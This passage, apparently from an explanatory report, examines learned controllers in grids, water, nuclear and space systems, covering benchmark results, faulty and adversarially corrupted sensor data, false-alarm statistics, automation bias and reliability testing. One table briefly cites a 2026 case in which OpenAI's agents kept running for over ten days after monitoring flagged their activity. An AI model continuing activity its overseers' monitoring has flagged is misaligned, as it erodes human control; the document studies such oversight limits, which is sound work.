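The winning agents rarely relied on learning alone. Since 2019 they have used a threshold set by hand, below which the agent does nothing, and many simulate several promising actions before choosing one. Expert systems with no reinforcement learning have also finished in the top three several times.

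Zetto and colleagues tested one of the strongest approaches in August 2026. Their agent is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. When a line's load reaches 98% of its limit, the agent simulates sequences of switching actions and picks the one that keeps the grid running longest. They tested it on the 14-substation grid over simulated 28-day months of 8,064 steps each. The last column below is calculated from their results.

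| Agent | Average share of the month survived | Standard deviation | Minimum share of months ending in collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Q-learning | 1.1% | Not given | – |
| No action | 10.5% | Not given | – |
| Standard policy learning (PPO) | 40.3% | Not given | – |
| PPO trained on progressively harder tasks | 51.2% | Not given | – |
| Tuned PPO with handwritten rules | 91.8% | 1,372 steps | About 19% |
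| Tree search, original reward | 92.8% | 1,323 steps | About 16% |
| Tree search, survival-only reward | 98.4% | 515 steps | About 6% |

The weakest agent kept the grid running for about seven hours, while a grid with no agent lasted almost three days. A controller can therefore cause a collapse that would otherwise have happened later or not at all.

The best result, 98.4%, may sound as if the agent failed in only 1.6% of months, but a collapse late in a month costs few steps. The standard deviation gives a better idea of how often it failed. If the agents lost m steps a month on average, with a standard deviation of s, the share of months with any loss must be at least

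m² / (m² + s²)

This is because concentrating the same total loss in fewer months would have made the results vary more than they did. For the best agent, m is 127 and s is 515, so at least about 6% of months, or one in seventeen, ended in collapse. The real danger could be much lower, since these scenarios strain the grid so badly that it collapses within days if left alone. But the figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they average the best performance from each of four training runs. Zetto and colleagues say in one place that the test months were held out from training and in another that they were used for training, so it is unclear how well the agent handled new scenarios.

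The simplest reward was the most successful. It gave the agent 1 for every step with the grid running and 0 after a collapse or an illegal action. A more detailed reward that included costs, overloads and spare capacity reduced average survival to 4,484 steps. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the extra goals diverted the search from keeping the grid running. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough for modern grids, and that search and handwritten knowledge of the physics may account for more of the agent's success.

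### Stressed and unfamiliar grids

Unplanned failures are a harder test. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* describes a simulated opponent that disconnects a random line from a list, waits while the grid recovers, and then repeats the process. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results for twelve versions of a PPO agent facing an opponent on the 14-substation grid. None completed a run. They survived between 4.6% and 5.0% of the steps, or at most about a day and a half of a 28-day month. The opponent may cut lines far more often than storms do, so the result is weak evidence of how long the agents would last on a real grid. It does show that an agent may be unable to respond usefully to a disturbance that operators routinely plan for.

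Faulty measurements cause a different problem, because the grid is healthy but the agent responds to wrong data about it. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested this on an already trained agent. At each step, their program had a set chance of replacing a measurement with zero or multiplying it by a random error. Faults lasted half an hour on average.

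With a 20% chance of a new fault at each step, the agent survived about 95% as long as it did with correct data. Survival and total reward mostly stayed above 90% of normal until a new fault occurred at every step. But the agent took more actions to earn the same reward, and when a fault changed its decision, the new action had almost nothing in common with the original. These percentages are relative to the agent's own normal performance, so an agent that usually survived half the month would score 95% if it survived slightly less than half.

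Tests with random faults also missed the worst cases. Tjhay and colleagues trained a second program to choose when and how to corrupt the measurements, and it cut both survival and reward to less than 30% of normal. An attacker could cause such errors on purpose. Broken sensors could also produce the same combination, but so rarely that a test with random faults could easily miss it.

Training data can also omit dangerous cases. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) trains networks to copy two conventional programs that choose actions through extensive simulation. One reduces the present load on the busiest line, and the other reduces the highest load that would follow the loss of any line. The second program performs better with and without outages. The training data exclude cases that these programs could not complete.

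*Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) trains an agent for local power networks on 10,000 simulated outages and tests it on another 100. Each training outage spreads from a single centre, so a storm that damaged opposite ends of a town at once would be a new kind of event for the agent.

Researchers can also train agents with explicit safety limits. Marchesini and colleagues distinguish between limits that must hold at every moment and limits on the total number of violations over a period. Power equipment usually needs the first kind, but the second is often easier to use in training. A common method maximises

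J − Σ λᵢ (Vᵢ − τᵢ)

where J is the expected reward, Vᵢ is the expected total of violation i, τᵢ is the allowed total and λᵢ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the limit allows an average of five overloaded steps a month. An agent could meet it with five brief overloads every month, or with none in 99 months and 500 in the hundredth. The formula treats the two the same, but the second could destroy a transformer.

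In all these tests, a collapse only ended a simulation. Zetto and colleagues expect a practical controller to use redispatch when switching no longer helps, which would probably prevent some of the collapses. *Learning to Run a Power Network Challenge*, a 2021 review of the competitions, envisions assistants for human operators rather than fully autonomous systems.

### Water supply

Water system operators usually have more time to respond. A reservoir holding 5,000 cubic metres will last ten hours if outflow exceeds inflow by 500 cubic metres an hour. Operators can often stop a pump or a chemical feed and supply customers from storage while they investigate. Contamination is harder to deal with because people may drink the water before anyone detects the problem.

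Some failures in pipes are much faster. If a valve closes suddenly, the moving water behind it stops and the pressure rises by approximately

Δp = ρ × c × Δv

Here ρ is the density of water, c is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δv is the change in the water's speed. With a density of 1,000 kg per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, suddenly stopping water that is moving at 1 metre per second raises the pressure by about 10 bar, enough to burst a weak main. A learned controller could cause this surge by closing a valve too fast, even if the final valve position it chose was reasonable. A fixed limit on how fast the valve can close would prevent it.

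Much of the research on learned components in water treatment concerns anomaly detection. One of the best-known datasets comes from SWaT, a small treatment plant that researchers in Singapore built for experiments. The dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days that include deliberate attacks on sensors and equipment. Some attacks have the same effect as an ordinary fault. For example, if a level sensor reads too low, the pumps may overfill a tank, whether an attacker changed the reading or the sensor broke.

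High scores on such data can be misleading, partly because of how researchers count successes. Under a common method called point adjustment, a detector that raises an alarm even once during an anomaly is credited with detecting all of it. Suppose a test lasts 100,000 seconds and includes 20 anomalies of 600 seconds each. A detector that raises an alarm at random in 1% of seconds has a 99.8% chance of raising at least one during any given anomaly. With point adjustment, it is credited with detecting nearly all 12,000 anomalous seconds and has only about 880 false alarms. Its F₁ score, which combines precision and recall equally, is about 96%, compared with less than 2% without the adjustment.

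The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often anomalies occur. If 12% of hours are faulty, roughly as in the SWaT test data, a detector that catches 99% of faulty hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones would be right in about 93% of its alarms. At a plant with one faulty hour a year, it would raise about 88 false alarms for each real fault. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and may lead to further mistakes.

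A detector trained on a week of normal operation may also flag snowmelt, a summer drought or a new pump as abnormal because its training data doesn't include them. Another plant will have different tanks, sensors and chemicals, so its engineers will normally need to train a new model. They also can't safely contaminate a town's water to collect data on faults missing from their records.

Simple physical checks transfer more easily. The change in the volume of water in a tank should equal inflow minus outflow. If the meters show 50 cubic metres entering and 40 leaving over an hour, but the level sensor shows no change, then at least one instrument is wrong or the tank is leaking. An engineer can apply this check to a new plant without any record of past faults, although it won't detect a chemical problem that leaves the flows unchanged.

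### Nuclear plants

At a nuclear plant, the main distinction is between software that advises staff and the protection system that shuts down the reactor. A protection system usually compares measurements such as temperature and pressure with fixed limits. It often has four separate channels and shuts the reactor down when any two detect a dangerous value. If each channel independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least three would fail, and so prevent a shutdown, would be about 4 in a billion. This calculation would not apply if all four channels ran the same learned model, because a single error in the model could make them all fail at once.

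No operating commercial reactor is publicly known to rely on a learned component for this decision. In the clearest public example of a deployment, the utility PG&E announced in November 2024 that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use a generative AI system to search and summarise technical documents. The system does not operate plant equipment. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has also developed software to sort condition reports, the notes that staff file when something at a plant seems wrong.

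Even an advisory system can contribute to an accident. Suppose it wrongly classifies a report about a backup generator as routine, and staff postpone the repair. The mistake has no effect until the plant loses outside power. When the Spanish grid collapsed on 28 April 2025, the country's running reactors shut down automatically and relied on diesel generators to power essential equipment.

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to produce heat. The heat is about 6% of full power immediately after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat at full power, that is roughly 180, 30 and 12 MW. A shut-down reactor is therefore safe only while cooling continues. If a document search returned an outdated procedure, the error would matter far more during a loss of cooling than on an ordinary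 day, when staff have time to check the procedure.

### Claimed benefits and recorded failures

Operators and developers mainly claim that learned systems save money and make better use of existing equipment. The 2021 review of the grid competitions reports that agents could reveal more of the grid's flexibility than humans can find. Marchesini and colleagues describe switching actions as virtually free compared with redispatch, but also report debate over how often operators can switch equipment without wearing it out. Savings estimated in simulations that ignore this wear may be smaller in practice.

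Results from real operations can also be hard to interpret. In 2019, Google and its research company DeepMind reported that machine-learning forecasts had raised the value of Google's wind power by roughly 20%. The baseline was a case in which the company made no advance commitments to deliver power at particular times. Some of the gain may therefore have come simply from making commitments, which a conventional forecast would also have allowed. PG&E's main claim for its document system, that staff will spend less time searching, is plausible, but time saved does not measure safety.

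Investigators have not attributed a power or water outage to a learned component in any well-known public case. Pendleton and colleagues write that if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, "the power might go out and pipes run dry". The lack of a confirmed case is modest evidence that current uses are fairly safe, since many of them only advise people or have conventional protection behind them. As with spacecraft, it provides little evidence about whether direct control is safe.

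Investigators may also miss a machine-learning component's role in a failure. The Iberian inquiry had 49 experts and produced a 472-page report, but it could not establish why about 208 MW of small wind and solar generation had reduced output or disconnected. If a wrong forecast left a grid short of reserves and a storm then brought down a line, investigators might reasonably name the storm as the cause without examining the forecasting model.

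## Why a human supervisor may not prevent the failure

Operators of grids, waterworks and satellites often respond to doubts about an automatic system by putting a person in charge of it. How much that person can prevent depends on their role. Sharma and Pursiainen describe three roles for people, as well as full automation. The third column below follows from their definitions.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing | Suggested use |
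|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves each important action in advance | The system does not act | Restoring service, and other decisions where an error could cause major harm |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | The system carries on | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human-in-command | Sets goals, safety limits and rules for when to call for help | The system carries on within those limits | Crises and disaster recovery |
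| Fully automated | Takes no part in routine operation | The system carries on within built-in limits | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds |

Requiring a human to approve every action is cautious only when inaction is safe. If a dam's control software proposes releasing water and the operator doesn't answer, the water stays behind the dam, which is harmless unless the reservoir is about to overflow. But if a satellite's software proposes an avoidance manoeuvre and nobody answers, the satellite stays on a possible collision course.

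### The time condition

Every kind of oversight needs enough time to work. A person can stop a failure only if

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

where T is the time from the start of the failure to the point of no return, after which no action can prevent serious harm. For a spacecraft, the left side also includes the time that signals take to travel both ways, about 25 minutes for Mars at its average distance. A person who only sets limits does most of this work in advance, but somebody still has to notice in time if the limits no longer suit the conditions.

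The failures described earlier ran out of time at different steps.

| Failure | Time available | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | Almost two hours | Noticing: the alarm software had stopped without any sign |
| Hitomi, 2016 | About six hours | Noticing: controllers had only brief contacts with the satellite |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Less than six minutes | Signal delay: the lander's signals took nearly ten minutes to reach Earth |
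| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 27 seconds from the first large loss of generation to the loss of the last link to France | Acting: operators had to connect the remaining reactors by hand |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | More than ten days after monitoring flagged earlier activity | Deciding: on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |

As far as investigators have reported, only OpenAI's agents were learned systems.

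Suppose a control-room operator needs 10 seconds to notice an alarm, 30 to find the cause, 20 to choose a response and 15 to carry it out. That takes 75 seconds, nearly three times as long as the Spanish operators had. Someone twice as fast would still be too late. Grid frequency can fall dangerously within about three seconds, so operators leave the first response to automatic equipment.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on conventional industrial automation, that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

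She also explained why diagnosis takes longer for someone who has only been watching. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation and must act on very little information. CISA similarly warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

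### Too many decisions

A supervisor may have hours to make each decision and still have too many to review. Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in 182 days, an average of one every 76 seconds. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one, eight reviewers would have to be on duty at all times, which would take more than 30 full-time staff. Those eight would be busy 99% of the time. Because close approaches don't occur at regular intervals, a long queue would form, and some approvals would come too late.

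A large company could afford more reviewers, but they would have trouble learning to do the job well because a careless reviewer would usually have the same collision record as a careful one. Suppose the average chance of a collision without a manoeuvre is one in a million. If reviewers rejected every manoeuvre for six months, the expected number of collisions would be about 0.2, and the chance of having none would be about 81%.

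The company could send people only the unusual cases. This would reduce the workload, but it relies on the software to identify which cases are unusual. If the model understates its uncertainty, its most dangerous mistakes would not reach the reviewer.

### Rare faults and false alarms

An alarm can direct a supervisor's attention to the few cases that need it, but when faults are rare, even a good alarm is usually wrong. Let p be the share of cases with a fault, s the share of faults that trigger the alarm, and f the share of healthy cases that trigger it by mistake. The chance that an alarm is real is

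P(fault | alarm) = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

If one case in 10,000 is faulty, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of healthy cases, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. In a million cases, the alarm would catch 99 of the 100 faults and go off in 9,999 healthy cases.

If the system checks one case a minute, the operator will get about 100 alarms a week, and one will be real. An operator who dismissed them all unread would be right 99% of the time. Catching every fault would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because the false alarms come from healthy cases. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half the alarms real, but making the system less sensitive to achieve this usually means missing more faults. CISA tells operators to compare expected false positives with the base rate of true ones, but in its fictional generator plan, erroneous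 alarms need only be "rare", with no number given.

Operators can't reliably monitor a system by watching the screens without an alarm. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring, and then asked who would notice when the alarm failed. Operators in Ohio faced that problem twenty years later. A traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

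### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag. Psychologists call the first kind of mistake a commission error and the second an omission error.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid. The experimenters chose the aid's mistakes in advance, so it was not a learned component. It handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to mention six and gave wrong instructions on six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the map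 and gauges were always right.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Failed to mention the event | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | About 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to mention, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. The "about 6.0" in the table is the total minus the other rows. It is high because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

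Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. They did worse on the events where the aid failed, and *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) treated that gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The abstract of the 1999 paper likewise reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which fits the events where the aid failed but not the full set.

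Which group did better depends on how much harm the mistakes do. The aid added about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and removed about six on the events it got wrong. If a mistake on those events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as one on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. For a learned component that fails mainly in rare and dangerous conditions, the ratio could be far higher. The 1.8 figure is rough, partly because the scoring was more lenient on the six unmentioned events, where any response counted as noticing.

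On average, the students underrated the aid, estimating that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who felt it took responsibility off them made more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a general warning about reliability is weak protection.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. On average, they missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to mention and followed 54% of its wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone, although two people who each missed 31% of events independently would both miss only about 10%. This may be because both members relied on the same aid. The co-pilot in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, to imitate other duties. Neither telling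 students that they must verify every instruction nor showing the word "Verify" beside each one had a significant effect.

Teaching students about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce the number of events they missed.

Professional pilots are also susceptible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots trained on cockpits with computer displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors, although the researchers found this link only in a later analysis. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals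 that had not been there, so an operator's honest account of an accident may be wrong about what was on the screen.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with this, since her training reduced one kind of error but didn't eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they usually do in a control room. The review covers many different tasks and aids, so it gives no single error rate that an infrastructure operator could use.

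### Lost skills

A supervisor who notices a problem may no longer know how to fix it. Bainbridge describes experienced operators who can change a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced operators overshoot and make the output swing around the target. Without practice, experienced operators become more like inexperienced ones, and when they take over, they may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own clumsy control.

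As automation improves, operators get less practice at taking over. Suppose a controller needs a person to take over once every 5,000 hours and five crews share the shifts. Each crew will handle a takeover about once every three years. If engineers make the controller ten times more reliable, that becomes about once every 28 years, so many operators will face their first real takeover late in their careers or never. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

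She also worried that the next generation of supervisors at automated plants would lack the skills of the first, who had been manual operators. CISA lists the same loss of skill among the risks of AI in OT. Neither measures how quickly skills fade, so it is hard to say how much practice is enough. The problem doesn't apply to tasks that crews could never do by hand, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds.

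### Judging a system by its own outputs

Engineers often install a controller because it can weigh more information than a person, or do so faster. Bainbridge pointed out that the supervisor then can't check the controller's decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She considered this task impossible, since designers had brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

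Learned components make supervision harder. An engineer can check a rule-based controller's decision rule by rule afterwards. A grid-switching agent that has searched several moves ahead may recommend an action that looks strange to a dispatcher. The dispatcher provides no protection if they accept every recommendation, but rejecting all the strange ones would lose much of the agent's benefit.

Bainbridge proposed that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. CISA suggests asking for explanations with each output, but calls it an open question whether current explanation techniques are good enough for operational technology. Checking the effect of an action is often easier than understanding the reasons for it. For example, a conventional power-flow calculation can predict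 whether a switching action will overload a line, regardless of how the agent chose that action.

An attentive supervisor may also miss a failure if all their information comes through the system they supervise. Anyone who relied on Hitomi's own attitude estimate, for example, would have concluded that the satellite was turning when it was not.

Automatic control can hide a growing fault even when every reading is correct. Suppose a controller keeps a water tank's level constant with a pump that can deliver up to 100 cubic metres an hour. Customers use 60, and a leak grows by 5 cubic metres an hour every day. The level stays steady for eight days because the controller increases the pump's output. By the time the level begins to fall on the ninth day, the leak has reached 45 cubic metres an hour and the operator has no spare pumping capacity. A display of the pump's output would have shown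 the trend within a few days. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual changes of this kind, and that they fail obviously rather than gradually.

### When oversight excuses a bad system

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that ineffective oversight also does harm of its own. He examined 41 documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight policy guidance documents, and ten documents about two disputed risk-assessment tools. Some of the documents restrict decisions based solely on automated processing, while others require "meaningful" human review. They rarely cite evidence that this oversight works, and Green finds that most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them.

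If he is right, a rule that requires oversight can make a faulty system easier to adopt. Officials accept the system because a person will check it, so they examine the system itself less closely. When the check fails, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the person.

Suppose a utility buys a learned controller without good evidence that it is reliable, and satisfies its managers by having a dispatcher approve every action. The dispatcher has twenty seconds for each decision and sees little besides the recommendation. If one of those actions causes a blackout, the log will show that the dispatcher approved it, although nobody established that the controller was fit for use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

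Green's evidence comes mainly from courts, policing and welfare, so it does not transfer directly to critical infrastructure. A grid operator can usually find out whether a line was overloaded, whereas it may never become clear whether a judge was right to detain someone. Nuclear and airline crews also rehearse emergencies far more than most caseworkers do. However, Green notes that much of his analysis applies outside government, because some of the policies he examined do too.

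Under his proposal, people would still supervise the algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify using one in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. For a power or water company, a safety regulator could handle the review and approval. This would require the company to test its supervisors as well as its software.

### What people can still do

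Accident reports give a one-sided picture of human supervision because they leave out the faults that operators corrected before an accident could happen. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, argues that safety specialists wrongly treat variation in human performance as a liability, when few of the usual safety measures would work without it.

Human operators can improvise, but the actions they improvise may not be safe. SOHO's recovery is a good example of improvisation, although a decision by the same team had contributed to the spacecraft's loss. In Spain, the steps that operators took to damp oscillations before the blackout also raised voltages, and the grid later collapsed from overvoltage.

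Bainbridge similarly concluded from research on problem-solving that people can be impressive when they have time but are less effective under pressure. SOHO's team had months after the initial loss, while the Spanish operators had seconds once the large disconnections began. A supervisor's value therefore depends heavily on T.

People also make mistakes without automation. In Skitka's first experiment, students without the aid got 18% of the ordinary events wrong, compared with 6% for students with it. Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues (2025), in *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics*, note that operators who review a space robot's data by hand can miss subtle anomalies, especially when they are busy. They propose a learned monitor on the ground to work alongside rule-based checks and human review. Their guiding principle is that adding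 the monitor should make the system safer.

They also name complacency as a risk, but give no error rates for operators with or without the monitor. An invented example shows why those rates matter. Suppose operators working alone catch 80% of all anomalies, and the monitor catches 95% of familiar anomalies but only 10% of unfamiliar ones. Operators who come to rely on the monitor catch only 30% of the anomalies it misses.

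| Type of anomaly | Caught by operators alone | Caught with the monitor, if operators stay alert | Caught with the monitor, if operators become complacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (95% of anomalies) | 80% | 99% | 96.5% |
| Unfamiliar (5% of anomalies) | 80% | 82% | 37% |
| All | 80% | 98% | 93.5% |

Even with complacent operators, the monitor raises the overall detection rate from 80% to 93.5%. But it more than triples the share of unfamiliar anomalies that go undetected, from 20% to 63%. If those are the anomalies that can destroy the spacecraft, the monitor may increase the danger despite the higher overall detection rate.

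### Making supervision more effective

Regular practice can preserve some of the skills that automation erodes. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator where that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so for extreme situations she recommended training in general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators can't rely on written procedures to handle unfamiliar events, because procedures can't cover every possibility.

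Independent instruments help with both false alarms and misleading displays. In the earlier example, about one alarm in 100 was real. Suppose a second detector with the same accuracy checks every alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's. About half of the alarms it confirms will be real, and the pair will still catch 98 of the 100 faults. The second detector adds almost nothing if it reads the same broken sensor as the first.

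CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings and their own senses. Similarly, Bainbridge supported wiring the most important control-room displays directly to the instruments and leaving the finer detail to software. Spacecraft controllers have fewer options because nobody can inspect the spacecraft in person, although ground radar or a telescope can sometimes show whether a satellite that has stopped transmitting is tumbling.

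Limiting the machine's authority can give people more time. If a controller can move a valve by only 2% a minute, a fully open valve takes 50 minutes to close, and an operator has a reasonable chance of noticing a mistake. The same limit would be dangerous in an emergency that required the valve to close at once, so engineers would need a separate protective device. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention.

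Operators can also measure how well supervision works, but they need more than the share of actions that a supervisor rejects. Suppose a dispatcher rejects ten of 10,000 recommendations, a rate of 0.1%. The oversight was perfect if those ten were the only dangerous recommendations, but useless if all ten were harmless and the dispatcher accepted 50 dangerous ones.

A better test is to include known errors in simulated work and count how many the supervisor catches. If the supervisor catches 29 in a row, there is about 95% confidence that they detect at least 90% of errors of that kind. This result may be optimistic, because people are usually more alert during a test than on a quiet night shift. Inserting errors into the live system would be more realistic, but Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would destroy operators' trust in it.

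### Matching oversight to the task

Sharma and Pursiainen recommend different oversight modes for different sectors, mainly for robots and other AI with a physical body. In the energy sector, they recommend that a person supervise inspection robots or approve their actions, and that people take command during large outages. In water systems, they would let robots carry out routine inspections under supervision but require approval for decisions that affect safety or continuity of service. In space, they accept full automation or supervision for routine work and keep strategic mission decisions for people.

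A sector is a very broad unit for choosing a mode. Electricity companies balance load in milliseconds, control voltage in seconds and plan maintenance over weeks, so no single mode would suit all these tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen also list criteria such as response time and the consequences of error, which are a better guide. They recognise that a system may need several modes at once, or have to switch between them. However, Bainbridge cites research finding that operators need time to move from monitoring to controlling, and they may have little time in a crisis.

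Gaube and colleagues describe increasingly demanding goals for a human overseer, who may need to take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. They also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns over days or weeks, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

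Systemic oversight could help with the volume of decisions. Nobody can carefully review a manoeuvre every 76 seconds, but an engineer can compare thousands of predicted satellite positions with later observations and find that a model regularly understates its uncertainty, which could allow the engineer to correct the model before that error contributes to a collision. This method works only for errors that leave a pattern in ordinary data, and it can't stop a sudden failure already under way.

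Both proposals rest on argument more than measurement. Sharma and Pursiainen draw on earlier research, regulations and technical standards, and report no experiment or operating data comparing their modes. Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a 2025 research seminar and illustrate it with examples from several fields. They write that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI are not yet understood.

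## What testing can show about rare failures

If a supervisor catches 29 planted errors in a row, the test shows with 95% confidence that they detect at least 90% of such errors. The same calculation applies to testing a machine. But a 10% failure rate is far too high for a function that could bring down an aircraft or a grid, and showing that the rate is half as high takes about twice as many tests without a failure.

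### Failure-rate targets

Civil aviation has the best-known target for rare failures. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failure conditions by severity and covers how to calculate their average probability per flight hour. For a catastrophic failure, the usual limit is about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that this means nobody should expect the failure in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. If a type flies 100 million hours in total, a rate of 10⁻⁹ gives an expected 0.1 failures.

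Industrial plants often follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which level 4 is the strictest. The standard limits failures per demand for equipment that acts only when needed, such as a reactor's shutdown system, and dangerous failures per hour for equipment that works continuously. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest rate anyone can claim for a continuously operating system.

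### The bound from failure-free testing

If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

Establishing an upper limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour therefore takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one unit, or 34 years on 10,000 units running at once.

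A system whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour meets the target, but it has only a 5% chance of completing this test of 3 billion hours without a failure. A system with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

After a small number of trials, n, with no failures, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of failure per trial is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The InnoCube satellite's learned controller completed seven manoeuvres in a row to within 1 degree, which is still compatible with a 35% chance of missing that accuracy on each manoeuvre. For the two Mars drives that a language model planned, the limit is 78%.

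The next table applies the bound to the IEC 61508 limits, as Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists them.

| Level | Maximum failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Maximum dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (342 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
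| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Testing is much more useful for a component that acts rarely than for one that runs continuously. A laboratory could put a shutdown system through 3,000 realistic emergencies, but nobody can run a single controller for 3,400 years. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. He accepts that measurement is unlikely to be practical in every case.

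### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if future use resembles the test and the software stays the same. For example, a grid controller might run for 3 million hours at many sites, all in summer, without a failure. The upper limit on its failure rate under those conditions would be one per million hours. If distribution shift then occurs, with ice storms making up 1% of its working hours, and the controller fails once in every 1,000 storm hours, its overall failure rate would be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one per 100,000 hours, ten times the limit.

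Running many units at once adds operating hours faster than it adds variety of conditions. Ten thousand satellites operating through one quiet year provide 88 million hours of experience but only one year of solar weather, and a single storm could later disable them all.

Software updates also restart the count of operating hours. If a company retrains its model every month and runs it on 10,000 units, each version accumulates 7.3 million hours, enough to support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To include hours from earlier versions, the company would have to show that the update added no new fault. This is hard with a neural network because retraining can change every weight.

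### Why ultra-high reliability is so hard to demonstrate

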